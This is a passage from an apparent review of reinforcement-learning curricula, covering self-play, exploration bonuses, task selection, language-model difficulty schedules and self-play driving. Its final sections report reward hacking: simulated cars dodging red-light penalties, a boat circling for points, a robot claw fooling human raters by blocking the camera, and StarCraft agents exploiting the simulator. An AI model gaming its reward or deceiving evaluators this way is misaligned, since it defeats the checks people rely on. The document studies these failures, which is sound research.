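| Easy | 66.4% | 49.2% | 92.5% |
| Hard | 69.9% | 53.0% | 94.5% |

Training on the full set mostly improved performance on problems the model could already solve, and it narrowed the range of problems the model could solve. Training only on hard problems let the model solve steadily more of the problems that the original model never had, but longer training made it forget easier ones. Nguyen and colleagues think the model stays so close to its pretrained state that it improves mainly on problems its existing representations suit. Training on a mixture of difficulties therefore does not guarantee that a model will progress to the hard problems.

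Plateaus and jumps can also occur without a gap between difficulty levels. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on one family of programming puzzles that it had failed in all 128 attempts. Ordinary training made no progress. They then gave partial credit for each test a program passed. This reward levelled off after about 100 updates, when the model still produced almost no complete solutions. After they switched to rewarding only complete solutions, the success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 more updates, then jumped to nearly 100%. Partial credit helped the model as easier problems did in the path-finding puzzle, but the researchers planned the switch, so this curriculum was partly designed.

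### One hard goal and no easier ones

Mixed training includes some problems the model can solve. *A Single Goal is All You Need* (Liu, Tang and Eysenbach, 2024) tested training without them. An agent controlling a simulated robot arm was given one example of a goal state, such as a block in the correct bin, and aimed for that state in every attempt. It received no rewards, demonstrations or easier goals.

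Their method, single-goal contrastive reinforcement learning, trains two networks. One turns a state and an action into a list of numbers, $\phi(s,a)$, and the other does the same for a possible future state, $\psi(s_f)$. Multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding up the results gives a score, which should be high if the action tends to lead to that future state. For each action in its past experience, the program takes a state $s^+$ that really did come later and some unrelated states, then adjusts the networks to increase

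$$\log \frac{e^{\phi(s,a)^\top \psi(s^+)}}{\sum_j e^{\phi(s,a)^\top \psi(s_j)}}$$

The sum includes the true later state $s^+$ and the unrelated states. If $s^+$ scores 2 and three unrelated states each score 0, the fraction is about 0.71, and training pushes it towards 1. The policy learns to choose actions that score highly for a given goal.

The agent always aims for the one hard goal while gathering experience, but its policy updates also use states it reached later as goals (Liu, Tang and Eysenbach, 2025, conference version). This resembles Hindsight Experience Replay (Andrychowicz et al., 2017), which relabels a failed attempt as a success at a different goal. If the arm knocks a block to the left instead of lifting it, the attempt becomes an example of how to move a block left. As the agent reaches more distant states, the relabelled goals can become harder without anyone choosing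 them.

Liu and colleagues tested their method on three robot-arm tasks and a spiral maze, with five training runs for each. Random actions never succeeded in 600,000 attempts at each arm task or 400,000 attempts at the maze. The table shows how many attempts the trained agents needed on average before their first success:

| Task | Attempts before first success |
|---|---|
| Put a lid on a box | 3,197 |
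| Move a block to another bin | 9,329 |
| Reach the centre of a spiral maze | 11,724 |
| Insert a peg into a hole | 15,895 |

In all three arm tasks, the agent first learned to move its hand, then to nudge or slide the object, and finally to pick it up and direct it. It learned these skills before it first completed the task. Every run eventually solved the arm tasks. Agents trained with SAC, a standard algorithm, rarely succeeded, even with hindsight relabelling or a reward for getting closer to the goal. A method that generated its own intermediate goals made some progress only in the maze.

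The researchers identified the skills by watching saved versions of the agent. Part of the order comes from the task, since an arm has to reach a block before pushing or lifting it. The order alone therefore doesn't explain why this agent got so much further than the others.

### A hidden reward that fades

Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*, traced the exploration to the representations $\psi$. They assume that $\phi(s,a)$ matches the average representation of the states that follow. Under that assumption, choosing actions with a high score for the goal $g$ is equivalent to maximising the total of a reward at every step, with later steps counting for less:

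$$r(s) = \psi(s)^\top \psi(g)$$

This reward measures how much a state resembles the goal in the network's representation, which may have little to do with the state's actual distance from the goal. Before training, all states have similar representations, so they all resemble the goal. Suppose each state is represented by a vector of length 1 whose similarity to the goal's vector is 0.8. Contrastive training removes the component that the visited states' vectors share, because it doesn't help tell those states apart. Their similarity to the goal falls towards 0, while unvisited states stay near 0.8 and so give more reward than visited ones. When the agent reaches the goal, training raises the similarity of the states along the successful path, and the agent starts to repeat that path.

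The algorithm has no explicit bonus, but its implicit reward shrinks with visits, much as a count-based bonus does. The proof that similarity falls to zero assumes a fixed goal representation and a symmetrical starting point, which real training doesn't guarantee, so the argument relies heavily on the experiments.

To find out whether neural networks were necessary, Bastankhah and colleagues built a tabular version for the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between three pegs. It stored a list of 16 numbers for each state and was told the effect of every move. The states the agent visited most had lower similarity to the goal before it solved the puzzle and higher similarity afterwards. When they replaced the lists with a separate score for each pair of states, the agent needed about 100 times as much experience and its success rate stayed low. Exploration therefore depended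 on compact representations, in which changing one state's numbers affects its similarity to many others, and did not require a neural network.

They also changed the representations directly in a maze with four rooms. When they gave a patch of floor a representation like the goal's, the agent went there often, even making detours on its way to the real goal. When they gave a whole room the opposite of the goal's representation, the agent avoided it. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because they altered the proposed cause and the behaviour changed as predicted.

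In the same kind of maze, the single-goal agent reached the goal in 98% of attempts, compared with 90% for PPO with an RND bonus. With random noise added to one room, as in the noisy-TV problem, the RND agent visited 91% of the enlarged set of states and the single-goal agent 36%. But success fell by similar amounts, about 11% for the RND agent and 8% for the single-goal agent. The two agents used different learning algorithms, so the bonus alone doesn't explain the gap.

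How far this kind of exploration can go is uncertain. In *Hyperspherical Contrastive Representations Unlock Planning and Exploration*, Park, Son and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to build towers of up to eight cubes without rewards or demonstrations. Agents with ICM or RND bonuses never succeeded on the eight-cube task in a billion steps. The successful method used contrastive representations, but also estimated how many intermediate stages each goal needed and gave the policy waypoints to aim for. Fixing the number of stages made the results substantially worse. By the working test, choosing waypoints this way makes the curriculum partly designed.

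### Attributing the order to a cause

The claim that a model learns easy problems before hard ones can be true by definition. If researchers call a problem easy because the model solves it often, the model will seem to master easy problems first. Ranking arithmetic problems by digit count avoids this circularity because digit count doesn't depend on the model's performance. Prerequisites raise a similar issue because they force the same order on every successful agent. In DoorKey, for example, an agent must pick up the key before it can unlock the door.

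To attribute the order to a bonus or an opponent, researchers need to remove that component, keep the tasks and the amount of experience the same, and record when each skill appears. If the skills appear in the same order but later, the component affected how fast the agent learned but not the order. For a language model that writes its own problems, researchers could save all the problems from one run and train a fresh copy of the original model on them in random order. If the copy learned the skills in the same order, the timing of the problems would not explain the skill sequence.

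A comparison without a bonus also needs careful interpretation, because the learning algorithm may still have a hidden incentive to explore, as it does in the single-goal agent. Such a comparison can show that an added bonus is unnecessary, but not that seeking new states is unnecessary.

The argument that an opponent creates the learning order is strongest when a skill has no value until the opponent changes. The random layouts in hide-and-seek probably made some games easier than others from the start, which might explain why agents learned to chase before they learned to handle objects. But that range of difficulty doesn't explain why seekers learned to use ramps only after hiders had learned to build shelters.

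## Do designed curricula beat emergent ones?

Removing an opponent or a bonus can show what it contributed, but not whether a designed curriculum would have worked better. A fair comparison between the two needs four controls:

- Equal computation, counting everything a curriculum uses, including second students, trial runs for scoring tasks and opponents trained beforehand.
- Training on the final task alone, because an agent that can learn the hard task directly doesn't need a curriculum.
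- The same tasks in random order. If a curriculum spends 80% of training on easy tasks and the random baseline spends 50%, the difference in results may come from the mix and not from the order.
- The emergent order replayed to a fresh learner. Researchers could save every opponent from a self-play run and present them to a new agent in the same sequence. If the new agent did as well as the original, anyone could reuse that sequence as a designed curriculum. If it did worse, the original agent probably benefited from opponents that adapted to its own mistakes.

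None of the studies below includes the replay, and only the language-model studies come close to shuffling the same tasks. Most of the studies below compare one designed curriculum with another, or add a designed curriculum to self-play, instead of comparing a designed curriculum with an emergent one.

### Learning the last round first

Chen and colleagues reran hide-and-seek with chosen starting positions. They explain their method with a repeated game of rock-paper-scissors that lasts up to $n$ rounds. If the first player wins all $n$ rounds, that player earns 1 and the second loses 1. As soon as the first player loses or draws a round, the game ends and both get 0.

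At the equilibrium, the first player wins each round with probability $1/3$, and so wins all $n$ rounds with probability $(1/3)^n$, or one game in 59,049 for ten rounds. A learner that always starts from the first round therefore needs on the order of $3^n$ samples. Better opponents don't help, since even two perfect players reach the tenth round only once in 19,683 games.

Suppose the learner starts at the last round. About one game in three brings the reward, so it soon learns that this position is worth 1/3 to the first player. It then starts one round earlier, where a win leads to a position it already values at 1/3, so it can learn from that value without waiting for the final reward. That position is worth 1/9, the one before it 1/27, and so on. Each round takes about the same number of samples, so the total grows in proportion to the number of rounds, $n$. In Chen and colleagues' experiments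 with one to ten rounds, the number of samples needed grew exponentially when the learner started from the first round and linearly when it worked backward from the last.

A version of the program that wasn't told which round was last, and instead stored the positions it had visited and restarted from those, did about as well.

A rough calculation suggests that the saving comes mostly from reaching the late rounds and less from the order of practice. If every game started at a randomly chosen one of the ten rounds, each round would get a tenth of the practice. The learner would then need about 100 units of practice, compared with 10 for the backward order and tens of thousands for the normal start. With $n$ rounds, the total for random starts would grow roughly as $n^2$.

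### Choosing where self-play begins

Larger games have no obvious last round, so the program has to estimate where the agents still have something to learn. Chen and colleagues give each stored position $s$ a weight:

$$w(s) = \alpha\,\big(\bar V_{\text{new}}(s) - \bar V_{\text{old}}(s)\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}\big(V_1(s),\, -V_2(s)\big)$$

$V_1$ and $V_2$ are the two players' estimates of their own results from that position. In a zero-sum game, $V_1$ and $-V_2$ should be equal. $\bar V$ is the average of $V_1$ and $-V_2$, taken before and after the latest update, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms. Suppose $\alpha$ is 1, and $V_1$ and $-V_2$ rise from 0.5 and 0.1 to 0.6 and 0.2. The 0.1 change in the average adds 0.01 to the weight and the disagreement adds 0.04, for a total of 0.05. Once both values settle at 0.4, the weight is 0 and the program stops choosing that position.

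These starting points form a designed curriculum by the working test in the first section, but the opponents still come from self-play. The experiments therefore compare self-play alone with self-play plus a designed curriculum.

The hide-and-seek rerun reached all four stages with half the samples of plain self-play, using the same learning algorithm. It had two hiders, one seeker, one box, one ramp and a single room. The program mostly started games with the hiders already inside the room while they were learning to build forts. It used starting positions near the walls more often when the seeker was learning to use the ramp.

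The method also did best in three football exercises, where one team tries to score and the other defends. The table shows approximate exploitability over three runs (lower is better). NeuRD is another method for finding equilibria.

| Exercise | Chosen starting points | Plain self-play | Fictitious self-play | PSRO | NeuRD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass and shoot | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
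| Run, pass and shoot | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| Three against one with a goalkeeper | 0.45 | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.85 | 0.81 |

Every method had the same amount of game experience within each exercise. The advantage over plain self-play is clear in the third exercise but uncertain in the first, where the standard deviation for plain self-play was 0.31, more than twice the size of the advantage.

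Starting from many stored positions also makes practice more varied, which could help whatever order the positions come in. In a predator-and-prey game, choosing positions using both terms of the weight worked better than using either term alone, so the choice of positions mattered. Running hide-and-seek with the same starting positions in random order would show how much of the saving came from their order.

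This method needs a simulator that can restore any stored position. Researchers can usually do this in a computer game, by rewriting the reset function if necessary, but not with a physical robot. Training must also include games played from the normal start, because otherwise the agents might master positions that rarely arise. Chen and colleagues start 30% of games this way. They prove that a learning algorithm guaranteed to reach an equilibrium keeps that guarantee as long as every normal starting state continues to appear.

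### POET's branching path

Chosen starting points lead back to a known game. *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* describes an algorithm with no final task. It begins with a simulated two-legged walker on flat ground and builds up a collection of obstacle courses, each paired with its own walker, by repeating four steps:

1. Mutate: when a walker scores at least 200 on its course, the program makes altered copies of that course, for example with wider gaps or higher stumps.
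2. Filter: the program keeps only copies on which the walker scores between 50 and 300, so that they are neither hopeless nor too easy. It gives priority to courses unlike those it already has.
3. Train: each walker practises on its own course.
4. Transfer: the program regularly tries walkers on one another's courses and replaces a course's walker if another does better.

Up to 20 courses are active at once, and new ones replace the oldest. A filter selects courses by difficulty, so the curriculum is designed, although nobody plans which course will lead to which.

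In one run, a walker on flat ground had learned to move forward without fully standing up. A copy then trained on a course with small stumps, where crouching made it stumble, and eventually learned to stand and jump. The algorithm transferred the copy back to the flat course, where it reached a score of 349. The original gait reached only 309 with the same amount of computation. About half of the roughly 19,000 attempts to replace a walker in each run succeeded. In three runs without transfer, the algorithm solved no courses in the hardest of three difficulty classes.

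The researchers also trained walkers on the final task alone. On three courses that POET had created and solved, the best scores from five direct attempts were 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6, far below the 230 that counts as solved. The walkers learned to stop in front of obstacles because they lost 100 points for falling.

A more demanding control trained a walker on a direct-path curriculum, which started on flat ground and raised the obstacle settings step by step towards those of a course POET had solved. The walker moved to the next step whenever it scored 200. This often worked for targets in the easiest class, but it failed to match POET on the two harder classes.

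The comparison favours POET in two ways. First, the direct path received only as many training steps as POET had used on the target's line of ancestors. POET trained up to 20 walkers at once, so a whole run could use about 20 times as many steps as one such line, though it also solved many other courses. Second, the researchers picked targets that POET had already solved, so POET could not fail. If they had chosen hard courses in advance, POET might never have reached them, and the paper acknowledges that POET cannot guarantee reaching a particular target.

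The settings to raise in the direct path were also picked at random, so its failure doesn't show that a better-designed curriculum would fail too. Training a new walker on the exact sequence of courses behind one of POET's successes would help show how much the sequence contributed and how much the transfers did.

### Selecting tasks by progress, regret or learnability

Other methods start with a range of tasks and use a program to choose among them. Any such method has to outperform domain randomization over the same range to justify its added complexity.

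Prioritized level replay, which Jiang studies in detail, mixes new random levels with levels the agent has already seen. Each visited level gets a score for how much the agent could still learn from it, such as an estimate of regret. Scores go out of date as the agent improves, so the program also favours levels it hasn't visited recently:

$$P(\text{level}) = (1-\rho)\,P_{\text{score}} + \rho\,P_{\text{stale}}$$

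With $\rho = 0.3$, a level with a 10% chance based on its score and a 40% chance based on its staleness has an overall chance of $0.7 \times 0.1 + 0.3 \times 0.4$, or 19%.

Jiang tested this on Procgen, a set of 16 games with automatically generated levels. Compared with random sampling, prioritized replay significantly reduced the gap between performance on training levels and on new ones in 7 games. Matiisen and colleagues' learning-progress teacher, described in the first section, did so in only 2 and widened the gap in others. Choosing levels by measured progress therefore did not reliably beat choosing them at random.

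One reason is that the scores can be wrong. In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) examined two common regret estimates on a robot-navigation task, using 2,500 levels that ranged from never solved to always solved. One estimate did not correlate with how much the agent could still learn, and the other correlated only weakly. Both gave high scores to many levels the agent had already mastered.

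They replaced these estimates with learnability, $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the agent's success rate. At regular intervals, their program tests the agent on thousands of random levels and keeps those with the highest learnability. In the standard setup, half the training levels come from this collection and half are new random ones. When four robots had to navigate at once, the earlier regret methods did no better than domain randomization, while learnability sampling clearly beat both. With one robot, all the methods had similar average success, but learnability sampling did better when each method was tested on its own worst levels.

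Regret worked well when the researchers could approximate it closely and exclude unsolvable levels, so poor estimates were a more likely cause of failure than the theory. Learnability, however, applies only to deterministic tasks that an agent either completes or fails.

Learnability sampling needs extra simulation because it tests thousands of levels. Rutherford and colleagues compensated by giving it fewer training updates in two of the four environments. In the four-robot task, all the methods had the same number of updates, so learnability sampling used more simulation in total.

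### The curriculum or the easy start?

A random baseline's performance also depends on the range it draws from. Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas (2026) trained five simulated four-legged robots with 14 curricula in *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?* Each terrain had eight settings, including slope, stair height and gap width, and a difficulty value scaled them all between flat ground and full strength.

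Three random baselines drew from terrain at full difficulty, terrain at a tenth of that difficulty, or terrain of all difficulties. The comparison also included an adapted version of a hand-designed curriculum common in robotics. It moves robots to harder terrain when at least half of them succeed and to easier terrain when they travel too short a distance.

The table shows success rates for two of the robots. The random test terrain was at a quarter of full difficulty. The structured terrain, such as regular stairs and trenches, did not appear in training. ACCEL alters stored levels with high estimated regret.

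| Training method | Go1, random | Go1, structured | Barkour, random | Barkour, structured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, full difficulty | 34.9% | 30.2% | 20.9% | 22.3% |
| Random, easy only | 61.6% | 38.6% | 59.5% | 28.3% |
| Random, all difficulties | 61.2% | 42.5% | 36.4% | 34.2% |
| Hand-designed terrain curriculum | 62.3% | 45.8% | 60.1% | 42.8% |
| ACCEL | 53.7% | 45.1% | 54.7% | 38.3% |
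| Replay by learnability | 45.1% | 40.5% | 31.1% | 45.2% |
| PAIRED | 28.9% | 37.3% | 23.0% | 27.1% |

On random terrain, practising on easy ground worked about as well as the hand-designed curriculum for both robots. If the only baseline had been training at full difficulty, the curriculum would have seemed responsible for a gain of 27 percentage points for Go1 and 39 for Barkour.

On structured terrain, the hand-designed curriculum beat all three random baselines. This suggests that adapting the difficulty helped somewhat, but it doesn't isolate the effect of order, because the curriculum and the baselines also used different proportions of easy and hard terrain. Replaying the curriculum's terrain in random order would remove that difference.

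The hand-designed curriculum was the best method, or not significantly worse than the best, in 13 of 20 comparisons across the five robots. ACCEL met that standard in 11, and full-difficulty randomization in none. Gilewicz and colleagues gave every student the same number of simulation steps, but PAIRED used about twice as many overall because the count left out its second student's steps. The rankings are less certain because the researchers did not correct for multiple comparisons and because Go1 and Barkour were still improving when training stopped.

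Sorting tasks by difficulty may help little if the tasks are poorly chosen. In *A Model-Driven Approach for Developing Families of Reinforcement Learning Environments* (2026), agents trained on random sequences of environments succeeded 10% of the time under the shorter budget, and ordering those sequences by complexity raised this only to 13%. A generated curriculum reached 100%, but it used different environments, so the result doesn't show how much its order mattered.

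### Driving and racing with both

*Scaling Curriculum Learning For Autonomous Driving* (Koprulu, Paz and colleagues, 2026) combines a designed curriculum with competition. It used prioritized replay to choose traffic scenes from real recordings, and trained a single policy through self-play to control all the vehicles. With 1,000 training scenes, the policy reached 99% success on new scenes a billion steps earlier than with random scene selection, which cut training time by 77%.

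With more scenes, prioritized replay using the best scoring rules still needed fewer steps than random selection, over 55% fewer with 10,000 scenes and 72% fewer with 80,000. Simple rules, such as preferring fast traffic, mostly did worse. Only a preference for crowded scenes matched prioritized replay at the largest scale, and that rule had shown no advantage with fewer scenes, so someone designing the curriculum by hand could not have relied on the smaller experiments to find it.

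Both methods drew from the same collection of scenes, so random selection is a better control than one with different tasks, although the methods repeated scenes in different proportions. Every condition used self-play, so the experiment measures the value of selecting scenes but not of having other vehicles that learn.

Self-play also affected the designed part of the curriculum. When some vehicles improved, their new routes created conflicts for others, so a scene could become useful again after the policy had nearly mastered it. Koprulu and colleagues found that this made old scores unreliable, and they got better results by spreading practice over more scenes. *MAESTRO*, described in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, similarly varies both the environment and the opponent in two-player games.

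In drone racing, people set the schedule in advance. Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, made three things harder during training:

- Opponents began as invisible objects that the drone could fly through, and later became visible and solid.
- The gates shrank from twice their normal size to normal size.
- The share of episodes that began at the start line rose from 5% to 95%. The others began partway round the track.

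The drone raced against earlier versions of itself 75% of the time, with newer versions more likely to be chosen. Otherwise, its opponents came from a fixed group of 20 policies trained in other ways, including some that ignored other drones.

In simulated four-drone races, this mixture had the highest completion rate of the methods tested and averaged 4.96 seconds per lap. Drones trained alone were slightly faster, at 4.93 seconds, but did not finish most of their races. In separate races between copies of the same policy, with one to eight drones, the average crash rate was 23% for the mixture and 78% for drones trained alone.

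The comparison of training methods varied the opponents but kept the schedule the same, so it is evidence for using varied opponents but not for gradually shrinking the gates. The methods also used different amounts of computation. Training took about 27 hours on one graphics card, not counting the time spent training the 20 fixed opponents.

Geles and colleagues introduced the schedule because agents otherwise have to learn difficult flight control and responses to opponents at the same time. Bansal and colleagues gave their wrestlers a temporary reward for standing and moving for a similar reason. In both cases, people designed the start of the curriculum and left more of the later learning to competition.

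### Schedules or mixtures for language models

In language-model training, it is easier to change only the order of the problems. *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* (Mordig, Opedal and colleagues, 2026) did this with arithmetic and logic problems whose difficulty depends on the structure of the reasoning. It compared training several models on an easy-to-hard schedule with training them on problems drawn at random from all difficulties, using the same number of training updates for both.

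For one kind of arithmetic problem, training covered one to five reasoning steps. The table shows accuracy on problems with 11 to 18 steps after training with GRPO:

| Model | Before training | Random mixture | Easy to hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 3% | 27% | 28% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 44% | 87% | 87% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20% | 28% | 30% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 69% | 75% | 76% |

Training helped far more than the choice of schedule. Mordig and colleagues also tried going from hard to easy and using wider or narrower ranges at different stages, but no schedule consistently beat the mixture. They mainly compared accuracy at the end of training, so a schedule could still make learning faster.

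*On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) found that a curriculum helped on the same kind of logic puzzle, in which each character either always lies or always tells the truth. A model trained first on puzzles with two or three characters and then on puzzles with four or five averaged 44.8%, compared with 41.2% for a random mixture and 31.0% before training. The order accounted for about a quarter of the total gain.

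The paper suggests that easy problems make a model's judgments of its own answers more reliable early in training. But scheduling also helped when a perfect judge graded the answers, so more reliable judgments can't be the whole explanation. Since Mordig and colleagues found no consistent benefit on these puzzles, the effect may depend on the model or the details of the schedule.

These are the most direct comparisons between a designed order and an emergent one, because a random mixture can produce an implicit curriculum, as the relay theory in the previous section explains. When it does, a schedule adds little. When the mixture contains no problems the model can solve, adding easier ones matters more than deciding when to show them. The robots' results on random terrain fit this explanation.

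### Effort, computation and a known target

A designed curriculum can save a great deal of training, but people have to supply more at the start:

| Approach | What people supply | Extra computation | Dependence on a target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | Stages and a rule for moving between them | Little or none | Needs a final task |
| Selecting tasks | A range of tasks and a way to score them | About 1% of training time in the driving study; a fifth to a quarter of simulation steps for some of the robot methods | Needs a range, but not one final task |
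| Choosing starting points | A game and a simulator that can restore positions | Storing and scoring positions | Needs the full game |
| POET | Ways to alter a course and limits on difficulty | Up to 20 courses at once; about 10 days on 256 processor cores per run | No target, and no guarantee of reaching one |
| Plain self-play | The rules of a suitable game | None for choosing tasks | No target skill, but the rules limit what agents can learn |

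The amount of design work varies within each row. The terrain curriculum needed only a test of success and a minimum distance, and the same settings worked for all five robots. The drone schedule relied on its designers knowing that large gates and harmless opponents would make racing easier. Self-play can need substantial design work too. In hide-and-seek, the researchers had to enclose the play area and find conditions in which the later strategies appeared.

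When designers know the target task, they can start training near the goal, measure progress towards it and drop tasks that don't help. But they can also tune the curriculum too closely to one test. For three of five robots tested, the method that did best on random terrain was not the best on structured terrain, so the best curriculum depended on which terrain the robot would have to cross.

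## Do the learned skills transfer, and what unwanted behaviour comes with them?

A designer can build a curriculum around the terrain a robot will have to cross, but self-play has no such target, so researchers have to find out afterwards what its skills are useful for. The skills might transfer to new opponents, new layouts of the same world, or different tasks. The best evidence on the first two comes from driving.

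### New drivers and new roads

Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, trained a driving policy in the Gigaflow simulator. Up to 150 cars, trucks, cyclists and pedestrians share a map, and a single network with six million parameters controls them all. Each agent earns reward for reaching its destination and keeping to its lane, and loses reward for collisions, red lights and harsh braking. Training covered 1.6 billion km in under ten days on eight GPUs and used no recordings of human drivers.

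The other drivers are not exactly opponents, but they improve along with the learner, so this is still self-play. Skills appeared roughly from easy to hard. In one test, an obstruction forced several lanes of traffic to merge into one:

| Simulated steps of experience | What the agents did |
|---|---|
| 100 million | Left their lanes and crashed |
| 1 billion | Drove forward, avoided collisions and sometimes changed lanes |
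| 5 billion | Began to merge, but usually failed from the far left lane |
| 10 billion | Sometimes merged from the far left |
| 100 billion | All merged reliably |

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues then tested the policy on three outside benchmarks without further training. In CARLA, the other cars follow hand-written rules and pedestrians sometimes dart into the road. Gigaflow's training maps were altered versions of synthetic CARLA maps, so this benchmark mainly tests transfer to new drivers. The other two, nuPlan and Waymax, use real roads reconstructed from recordings, so they also test transfer to new layouts. The policy beat the best earlier specialist on each benchmark.

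The driving policy had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenarios on Waymax and 15 in 1,118 on nuPlan. After reviewing every collision, the researchers judged the policy to be at fault in five of the Waymax cases and none of the nuPlan ones. In about 42% of the Waymax collisions, the car was already touching something, typically a pedestrian, when the scenario began. The collision counts are stronger evidence than the judgments of fault, because the researchers were assessing their own system.

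The paper's figure of 17.5 years of driving between incidents comes from traffic in which every driver was a copy of the same policy, set to prioritise safety, so it doesn't measure transfer.

### Competition or variety?

*TerraZero* (2026) describes Gigaflow as a combination of self-play and domain randomization. Gigaflow stretched, sheared and mirrored the maps at random. It also gave each agent its own vehicle size and reward weights, so some drivers were cautious and others ran red lights. No agent could see another's weights, so each had to cope with unpredictable neighbours. The policy faced both improving traffic and this variety throughout training, so its benchmark scores do not separate their effects.

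Some of the transfer plausibly comes from the variety. For example, nuPlan includes places where people drive on the left, and mirroring a map turns right-hand traffic into left-hand traffic. Gigaflow also discarded up to 80% of the experience from each round, keeping moments when an action turned out measurably better or worse than expected. By the working test in the first section, that filter makes the curriculum partly designed.

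A second driving project gives more direct evidence that variety in training helps skills transfer. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained similar policies on a map of Tartu, the Estonian city where they hope to use them. At first these policies made no meaningful progress in CARLA because they steered too much or too little. The researchers fixed this by varying each vehicle's response to steering and acceleration by up to 10% during training, without giving the policy this information. Both versions were trained with self-play, so self-play alone was not enough for the skills to transfer.

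Even then, the policies transferred much less well than Gigaflow's. The table compares Gigaflow with the project's better policy on Waymax, a transformer (higher is better):

| Benchmark | Gigaflow | Sisask and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| CARLA Leaderboard | 93 | 29 |
| CARLA, LAV routes | 99 | 17 |
| CARLA, Longest6 routes | 92 | 23 |
| Waymax | 99.2 | 96.4 |

The transformer was about a tenth of the size of Gigaflow's network and trained on 57 years of simulated driving, compared with about 9,500 for Gigaflow. It had also never seen CARLA's maps. Any of these differences could explain part of the gap, so the claim that self-play transfers to new roads holds much better for one very large training run than for a small one.

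Another option is to include the new layout in training. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) runs self-play on a map of the target city, so the policy can adapt to it without recordings of anyone driving there.

### Different tasks

The best-known attempt at transfer to different tasks is DeepMind's 2021 XLand project. Agents played generated games in generated three-dimensional worlds, often with other agents that had conflicting goals. In the final generation, each agent trained for 200 billion steps on about 3.4 million tasks, drawn from roughly 700,000 games in 4,000 worlds. After training, the agents earned at least some reward on nearly all the generated test tasks that a person could do. They could also take part in games they had not trained on, including hide-and-seek and capture the flag.

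DeepMind's adaptive agent of 2023 could work out an unfamiliar problem over a few attempts, about as quickly as people do. DeepMind credited this to an enormous and varied set of tasks, a large network with a memory, and an automated curriculum designed to favour tasks at the edge of the agent's ability. The XLand agents of 2021 also had a designed curriculum, with a filter that removed tasks that were too easy or too hard.

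Transfer from a single competitive game has been weaker than in XLand. The hide-and-seek agents gained slightly on three of five new tasks, and language models that improved at mathematics after playing text games gained much of the same benefit from imitation. The contrast suggests that breadth of tasks matters more for this kind of transfer than pressure from opponents, but only tentatively, because the projects also differed in scale, networks and tests.

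### Why an emergent curriculum is hard to steer

A person who writes a training schedule can remove a stage that teaches something bad, but self-play has no list of stages to edit. Researchers choose the rules, the reward and the learning algorithm, and training then strengthens whatever behaviour wins under those conditions.

Small repeated games show how sensitive the result can be. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each gains by defecting whatever the other does. Dharna and colleagues recount three experiments with a repeated version:

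- Agents that learned independently defected continuously.
- Agents trained with a method called LOLA, which takes into account how an agent's actions will change its opponent's learning, discovered tit-for-tat. They cooperated at first and defected only after the other player did.
- Agents trained with a later method, M-FOS, discovered extortion, in which one player makes cooperation worthwhile for the other while keeping the larger share of the gains.

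Both methods let an agent influence how its opponent learned. The resulting cooperation and extortion surprised the researchers, who had specified neither.

The Tartu drivers developed their own convention for giving way. Sisask and colleagues set up 63 encounters in which one vehicle approached on a main road and the other on a side road marked with a give-way line. There were no collisions, but the vehicle on the main road gave way in 59% of the encounters. Hiding the line from the agents changed the outcome of only one encounter. The drivers had learned to negotiate with copies of themselves, but had not learned the rule that human drivers would expect them to follow.

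This matters when the other driver is not a copy of the policy. In CARLA, the policy sometimes pulled out to overtake while another car was coming towards it. Both cars braked, neither moved again, and the route ended. *SPACeR* (2025) identifies divergence from human behaviour as one of the main obstacles to using self-play drivers on real roads, because a policy that maximises reward may fail to coordinate safely with people.

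### Winning by way of a flaw

Training also strengthens behaviour that succeeds because of a mistake in the simulator or the scoring. In Tartu's simulator, a red light was a coloured line across the lane entering the junction, and a car lost reward for crossing it. The line did not extend across the oncoming lane, so some cars swerved into that lane, went round the line and drove through the junction without a penalty.

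Sisask and colleagues inspected 110 red-light violations in CARLA and found this trick in about 16%. In the rest, the light had changed after the car crossed the line, which CARLA counts as a violation but the training reward did not. The researchers believe Gigaflow used a very similar reward for traffic lights, yet its policy committed very few violations. The loophole therefore doesn't always lead to the trick, and nobody has explained the difference.

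Dharna and colleagues collected 26 accounts of surprising behaviour, 16 of them newly documented by the scientists involved. Several concern rewards that agents satisfied in the wrong way:

| Setting | What earned reward | What the agent learned | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pokémon Red | Screens unlike earlier ones | To stay near animated water, flowers and characters in the first town | A higher threshold for novelty, after which it explored the rest of the map |
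| StarCraft II battles | Damage to enemy health or shields | To let enemy shields regrow and damage them again | A patch, after which agents found a way to break the simulator |
| CoastRunners, a boat race | Game score | To circle in a lagoon hitting three targets, scoring 20% more than human players on average | It never needed to finish the race |
| NetHack, a dungeon game | Game score | To stay on early levels and kill monsters | Many high-scoring entries in a 2021 contest did this |
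| Robot claw | A person's judgement of video clips | To hold the claw between the camera and the object, so that it seemed to be gripping it | The researchers added visual cues for depth |
| PAIRED, with forces on a robot's joints | The gap between two students' scores | To push harder on one student than on the other | Training failed in this setting |

Only the first and last of these examples involve a novelty bonus or another agent setting the tasks. The others come from ordinary rewards, so exploiting flaws is a problem for reinforcement learning in general, including autocurricula. The collection also doesn't show how often agents exploit flaws, because people record only the surprising runs.

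An autocurriculum adds continued pressure to look for loopholes. An agent on a fixed task can settle on an intended solution that scores well. In competition, the other side may soon counter that solution, which makes any loophole that restores the advantage valuable. The hide-and-seek seekers discovered box surfing only after the hiders had locked away the ramps.

### Traits that spread without a reward

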